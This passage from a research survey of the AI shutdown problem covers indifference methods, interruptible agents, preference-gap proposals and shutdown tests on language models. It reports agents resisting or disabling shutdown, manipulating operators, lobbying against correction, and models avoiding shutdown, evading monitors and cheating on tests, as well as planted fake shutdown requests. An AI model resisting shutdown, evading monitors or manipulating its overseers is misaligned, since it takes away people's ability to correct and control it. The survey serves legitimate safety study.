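But the AI ignores almost everything that will really happen. It counts only two cases, and in both, the button's position doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it. The AI would therefore bet, at slightly better than even odds, that a button will stay up while someone is pushing it, and it would nearly always lose. Like Armstrong's 2015 agent, it also has a reason to stop people from resisting after a failed press. The post's author would have preferred a solution that avoids such counterfactuals, but was unsure whether one existed.

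### Agents that learn from interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied a narrower problem in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the robot earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside.

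Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot not to treat these rescues as part of its task. They model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, imposed from outside. An agent is safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as well as it could if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent does this depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of each action in each state. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards a target, in which γ is a discount on later rewards:

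- Q-learning: r + γ × (the value of the best action in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

A Q-learning robot that someone stops in the rain may learn that stopping outside earns nothing. But it bases the value of being outside on the best action it could take there, so it keeps going out. Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible. Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate, so the value it assigns to going outside falls.

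To prove that Sarsa fails, Orseau and Armstrong use an agent with a discount factor of γ = ½. It can stay put and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or visit a second place and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2. If people interrupt it in the second place at least half the time, forcing an action that earns 0, going there is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns never to go. They repair Sarsa by calculating its target from an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

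The guarantees require the button to fail sometimes, because an agent that people interrupt too often may not explore enough to learn its task. The chance of failure shrinks towards zero, but slowly. In one of the proofs it is 1/log(t + 1) at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it could shrink faster.

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for much more capable agents. They write that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, is "not a good candidate" because it does not explore enough to be sure of learning the best behaviour, although the Arbital page lists it among the interruptible agents. Their proof covers a related agent that explores at random from time to time, and only in deterministic environments.

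In *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017), Armstrong connected these results to his earlier proposal to compensate an agent for a change of goals. An interruption changes the agent's behaviour but not its reward function, and Q-learning's estimates do not depend on how the agent is currently behaving. A Q-learner therefore estimates the same value with or without the interruption, so the compensation is zero.

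*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) describes a simulated robot that can take a longer route to step on a button that disables its interruption mechanism. The paper notes that policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible without modification.

### What interruptibility leaves out

Some press reports treated the paper as a general way to build off switches. Yudkowsky objected in *Interruptibility* (2017), another Arbital page, that the method only changes what an agent learns from an interruption that has already happened. An AI could work out in advance that a shutdown would interfere with its goals, without learning this from an interruption. If it also understood its own code, it would have no reason to keep the part that makes it interruptible.

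On the *Utility indifference* page, he attributed the success to a limitation of Q-learning. The algorithm assumes that the agent will always take the best action next, so it cannot represent an interruption. He thought a generally intelligent AI was unlikely to share this limitation.

Orseau and Armstrong had claimed more than that, offering their universal agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. Their proof shows that an agent can be extremely good at learning about its environment without learning to resist. But their model treats the interruption mechanism as part of the agent, not part of the environment, and the agent never plans around it. The model therefore leaves out the agent's knowledge that it can be shut down, which is what makes shutdown a problem.

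They pointed out one case their method does not handle. An agent that people shut down at 2am every night should arrange its work so that the shutdown does little harm. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again will not do that, and they thought the case might need a completely different solution.

### Armstrong and O'Rourke's toolkit

By 2017 "indifference" covered several different methods. Armstrong and O'Rourke, in a paper they revised in 2018, sorted them by three aims:

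- to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving it a reason to manipulate that event
- to make it behave as if an event could never happen
- to move it from one reward function to another without its planning for the change

The second aim is effective disbelief, and their theorem about it applies to any event Z whose probability the agent cannot influence. Take an agent that has accurate beliefs and gets a constant reward c if Z happens and its usual reward R otherwise. Its expected reward is

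P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z].

The agent can change only E[R | not Z], so it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises R and thinks Z is impossible. If it could influence Z, it would also try to cause or prevent Z, depending on how c compares with R. The theorem therefore applies to Armstrong's gate but not to a button within the AI's reach.

The wristband robot shows why the first aim is hard. The robot loses 1 whenever it asks for ID itself. A human checks 1% of customers, corrects any mistake and penalizes the robot by 1. When the robot gives a wristband to an underage customer, it therefore loses an average of 0.01 in penalties and gains an average of 0.99 at the bar.

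Armstrong and O'Rourke give three remedies besides compensating the robot when it moves to the bar, and prove that under each of them the robot gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults. The first bases the bar reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. The robot cannot change that, but its reward no longer depends on the real wristband, so this remedy does not suit an off switch that people actually want to use. The second counts the bar reward only for customers whose ID a human has checked, a rare event outside the robot's control, much like the gate and the die. The third uses effective disbelief to make the robot act as if a human will check everybody.

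None of this solves the switch problem, since the agent still has no reason to preserve its compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later work would go beyond indifference and produce agents that help people correct them.

### Symptoms and humility

A commenter on the Arbital page thought that indifference missed the point of corrigibility. They saw two more natural ways to solve the switch problem. An AI could be uncertain about what it ought to value and treat people as a source of evidence, or it could adopt its users' own preferences about shutdown and self-modification. The commenter thought either would probably work if researchers solved the rest of the control problem. They saw a reason to study corrigibility separately because of an intuition that it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet understood. In their view, indifference didn't explain that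 humility and dealt only with "some of the symptoms".

MIRI's own description of corrigibility supports the complaint. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes a corrigible agent as one that recognises it is flawed or unfinished and helps its operators improve or replace it. An indifferent agent need not recognise any flaw in itself. It can be entirely confident in U_N and still let people press the button, because the correction term leaves it with nothing to gain or lose from the press.

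But uncertainty about values may not be enough to make an AI accept shutdown either. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that wants to make paperclips in people's favourite colour but does not know which colour it is. The AI asks, learns that it is red, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. It had a reason to defer to people only while they knew something it needed to learn. Indifference does not depend on the AI having anything left to learn, which is an advantage over uncertainty if the AI's makers have given it the wrong goal.

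## Later theorems, rival designs and tests, 2017 to 2026

Carey tested that advantage in 2017 with a small game. An AI learns what people value from the instructions they give it, but there is a 10% chance that its programmers have made a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases the error makes people lose 50. Their average loss from such errors is 2.5, more than the 2 they could gain at best. Telling a faulty AI to shut down doesn't help if it can ignore the instruction. If its programmers hard-code it to obey, people can stop it before it does any damage, and they expect to gain 0.9.

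This works only if the AI has to pass through a state where the button is available. Carey then let the AI go around that state, and used a naive form of indifference to compensate it for shutting down. Once the AI reaches the button, shutting down gives it the same value it would expect from carrying on. Suppose that value is 10. If going around is worth 9.99, the AI goes to the button and people keep their 0.9. If it can reuse the button's parts and going around is worth 10.01, it goes around, and no instructions can give people a positive expected result. The compensation is based on what the AI expects once it is at the button, so it can't offset what the AI gains by never going there.

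The programmers could instead base the compensation on what the AI would earn by avoiding shutdown. But then the AI would be exactly indifferent, and nothing would determine what it did. If it broke ties by deferring to people, it would defer whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown. That would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy, and Carey left the problem unsolved.

### Four conditions for obedience

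Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what indifference needs to succeed. Their standard has three parts: the agent shuts down on request; its overseer is "vigilant", meaning it requests shutdown whenever that would be better than letting the agent continue; and shutting down does no net harm, so the agent cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

They prove that an indifferent agent with a large enough penalty for ignoring requests meets a slightly weaker standard, under which it obeys every request that actually occurs, if four conditions hold:

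1. When the agent plans as if nobody will ask it to shut down, its plans leave the overseer vigilant.
2. Those plans also leave it able to shut down later, along with any subagents.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting down causes no net harm.

The second condition rules out the heavy-machinery failure by assumption. The first assumes that the agent's ordinary work will not impair its overseer's judgement, and Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which it does. An operator wants the agent to shut down half the time and, if left alone, asks for it on exactly those occasions. The agent gets a higher normal reward if it manipulates the operator, who may then fail to ask. An indifferent agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The operator's average payoff is −¼, which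 is worse than shutting the agent down at the start. The agent manipulates the operator for the sake of its normal reward, not to avoid the button, and indifference gives it no reason to care that this also affects whether the button is pressed.

The causal version of indifference, which uses do(no press), can replace the second condition with a much weaker one, that some way of obeying exists. But it fails on the same counterexample. Carey and Everitt propose turning the three parts of their standard into fixed constraints on what the agent may do. This works by definition, but applying it directly requires the human's true utility function, and they point out that makers who had that could build an AI to maximise it instead.

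### The car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, first released in 2019, Holtman (2020) claimed to meet all five of the 2015 requirements. The paper describes a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility until people press a button to stop petrol production, and subtracts 2 afterwards. Each electric car always adds 1. By default, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. An uncorrected agent lobbies for delay, and with enough influence it puts off the press for as long as the factory runs.

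Holtman's correction term has the same two parts as the 2015 term, but both are calculated from the state of the world at the moment the button is pressed. The corrected agent never lobbies, and it builds petrol cars for six steps before switching to electric ones.

The calculation starts from the actual state, so any bad luck before the press still counts, and an agent would gain nothing by tying the button to a coin flip. But it uses a press that has no effect as the comparison, so it presumably shares the problem Armstrong's 2015 method has with failed presses.

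Soares and colleagues had placed the utility function outside the world of their model, where nothing could damage it. Holtman put the reward function inside the simulated world, which gave the agent a reason to protect it, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. The agent would still drop its correction term in exchange for enough extra petrol cars. It refused four but accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number required to 5,006. But too large a penalty could make an agent devote excessive resources to guarding itself against giant meteorites.

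The correction term alone does not solve the subagent problem, because the agent is indifferent to whether it can stop a second assembly line that it builds. Holtman added a penalty that applies whenever an agent with the shutdown goal would earn too little from the current state. With this penalty, the agent built a line that it could stop. But a line that made only petrol engines would not trigger the penalty, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will want to keep their subagents controllable because they may need to give those subagents new tasks.

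So the design meets the fourth requirement only by assumption. The second and third depend on tampering leaving the agent worse off. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised car production by 1%, for the same reason that Carey's AI bypassed the button. When Holtman applied only 90% of the correction term, the agent still built a stoppable subagent, but it also lobbied a little.

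### Three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed that similar difficulties affect many agents that do not maximise expected utility. The first of three theorems shows that an agent will try to prevent a button press if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers the button pressed. This holds under six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no objection to tampering as such. The third theorem shows that a patient agent, meaning one that will sometimes give up utility now for more later, will in some cases also give up utility now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more.

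The second theorem explains why useful agents tend to have preferences about the button in the first place. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible courses of events. An agent "weakly prefers" X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. There are three premises:

- **Option Set Independence:** whether the agent weakly prefers X to Y does not depend on what other options it has.
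- **Transitivity:** if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, it weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both.

Thornley concludes that if the agent has no preference between X and Y, it ranks anything better than X above Y and anything worse than X below Y. The same holds with X and Y swapped. He proves this by noting that under Completeness, an agent with no preference between two lotteries must like them equally. By Transitivity, if it prefers a third lottery to one of them, it also prefers that lottery to the other.

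Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. Each short life can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long life, so the agent has no preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

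Thornley points out that Armstrong's compensation violates Option Set Independence. The compensation changes with the agent's prospects, so a bonus for staying on also raises the value the agent assigns to the button being pressed.

### A lack of preference between different lengths

Thornley proposes giving up Completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options without liking them equally. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Suppose the agent likes a short life with 3 facts exactly as much as a long life with 3. If the long life gains a fact, the agent prefers the long life and has a reason to block the button. If the short life gains the fact instead, the agent has a reason to press the button. But with a preferential gap between the two lives, the agent can still lack a preference after either addition.

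The proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. The agent prefers a trajectory with 4 facts to one of the same length with 3, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however many facts each contains.

It still has to do something, so the training aims to make it choose at random between lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026, in gridworld experiments that Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes. Their agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can step on a button that delays shutdown. The experiments use two measures:

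- Neutrality is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. It is highest when all lengths are equally likely.
- Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects in a run of a given length with the most it could expect to collect in that time, and averages this ratio over the lengths it chooses.

The agents learned to score close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that these agents lose too much. In one grid, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent delays shutdown. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a two-step run and two in a five-step run. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 2 coins and has a Neutrality of 0, while one that delays it half the time averages 1.5 coins and has a Neutrality of 1. Both have a Usefulness of 1. If the five-step run offered 100 coins, the second agent would average only 50.5.

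Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. This is a weak objection to the measure in this gridworld, because the agent gets the extra coins by delaying shutdown, which the training is supposed to prevent. The objection is stronger where nobody wants the agent to stop and a longer run would let it do more good.

### Goals that accept updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also criticises POST for its effect on performance, and adds that such an agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. That resembles effective disbelief. Hudson's alternative, first released in October 2025, converts nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown:

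1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one.
2. Estimate what each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. Reward the agent by that amount as soon as it selects the action, whether or not it refuses updates, and make it care only about this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

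Suppose a robot can either go straight to a target and refuse to shut down on the way, which is worth 10 under its original goal, or make a detour to disable the shutdown signal, which is worth 9. Under the new goal, going straight is worth 10 whether or not the robot refuses. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdown, its best choice is to go straight and accept, which is worth 10.1.

As with indifference, the agent plans as if no update will ever take effect. But it slightly prefers accepting updates, and because its reward comes before the action takes effect, it gains nothing by tampering with its own goal. The method still works only if tampering has some downside for the agent, which otherwise has no reason to avoid blocking updates. It also assumes that refusing an update has no downside. If people would attack a machine that refused, the agent might have a reason to prepare for that,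 as with a failed button press.

Hudson claims to meet the first, second, third and fifth requirements from 2015, and offers an extension for the fourth. The extension penalises actions that create incorrigible agents, but someone has to list those actions. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could consist of training neural networks on incorrigible goals, which would exclude writing careless software for heavy machinery.

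In one gridworld, the transformed agent usually accepted shutdown from an approved source and disabled an unapproved one, as intended. Agents from four other training setups almost never did. Hudson also tried the method on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt offered a way to avoid the monitor, they took it 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% with the transformed one. With the transformed goal, they still cheated 92% of the time, because the transformation makes a model accept correction without improving its original goal.

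### A challenge to the difficulty of the problem

Thorstad argues that this literature has not shown the shutdown problem to be hard in the cases that matter most. He challenges the claim that people could not shut down an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, so he considers only agents whose actions would lead to one. He also drops the rule against an agent causing its shutdown button to be pressed, since such an agent might do well to encourage people to stop it.

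In Thornley's first theorem, the agent acts before anyone has asked it to do anything. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat food it has found but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Such an agent would object to tampering with the button after a request, so the theorem would not apply to it.

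Thornley doubted that anyone could be confident of training a sufficiently general and strong aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion separately only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. An agent can fall short of doing everything people want without being nearly that bad.

Carey's game partly answers Thorstad. The AI with the sign error receives every instruction and still causes the loss of 50, because learning what people want doesn't change which action its faulty reward function ranks highest. Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show such errors to be likely. But Armstrong's explosives were only a backup, which can be worth having even if the makers probably got the AI's motives right.

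### Shutdown tests on language models

Current language models have no explicit utility function to add a correction term to, which is the difficulty RolfAndreassen raised in 2010. Researchers can still measure what models do when told to stop. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the instructions clearer, which suggests that ambiguity caused much of it.

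In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

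The researchers also ran a smaller test with no signatures. Separately, they planted 32 unauthorised requests per model in files and other data that the models read, where the right response was to carry on working. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Non-compliance with signatures | Non-compliance without signatures | Stops on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
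| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that complied most readily with genuine requests also tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop. But doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the failures. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In those responses, the most common reason models gave was that the task came first, at 26%, though a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

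The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other language models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, and their scores averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. The tests also cover only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would score as fully compliant.
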